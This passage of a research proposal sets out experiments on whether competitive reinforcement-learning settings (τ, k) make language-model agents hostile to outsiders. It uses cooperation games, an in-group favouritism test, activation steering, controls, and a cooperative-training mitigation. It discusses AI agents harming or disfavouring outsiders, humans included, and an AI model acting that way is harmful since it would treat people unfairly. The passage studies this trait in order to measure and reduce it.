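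Models also differ widely in how much they cooperate to begin with. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that some hardly ever cooperated, while Anthropic's leading models always cooperated with a partner that always cooperated, and did so much less with one that never did. Each model should therefore take the tests before training as well as after. The tests should include unfamiliar models as opponents, because most models in that study cooperated no more with other models than with copies of themselves.

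*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) uses another suitable test, borrowed from psychology. An agent belongs to a group with an arbitrary name and divides resources between a member of its own group and a member of another. Since the groups differ only in name, any preference for the agent's own group is favouritism, and the researchers could test whether training with τ = 1 or k = 1 increases it.

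Researchers could also examine the model's internal activity. *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (2025) compared this activity when a model gave hostile and non-hostile responses to outsiders. Adding the difference to the model's activity made later responses more hostile, and subtracting it made them less hostile. If training with k = 1 shifted a model's activity in the same direction even in neutral conversations, that would suggest but not prove a general change, because the pattern might partly reflect hostile wording.

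The four versions should train against the same fixed set of opponents. In self-play, those with k = 1 would probably face more attacks, and they might become hostile because of the attacks rather than the reward. A fifth version should receive the same amount of reinforcement learning on a task without opponents, a comparison missing from the studies by El and Zou and by He and colleagues. Each version would need several independent training runs, since a single run could produce an unusually hostile or friendly agent by chance.

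Language models have already been trained on a great deal of text about loyalty and rivalry, which complicates the experiment whatever the settings of τ and k. Repeating it with small networks trained from scratch in a gridworld would avoid this problem, but the same network would need to be able to play both the contest and the tests.

Finally, some of the models with k = 1 could play a cooperative game in 2% of their training, the share that made such a difference in CoinRun. If those models stopped harming outsiders in the tests and still competed as well as the rest, developers could reduce the risk while keeping nearly all of the competitive training.
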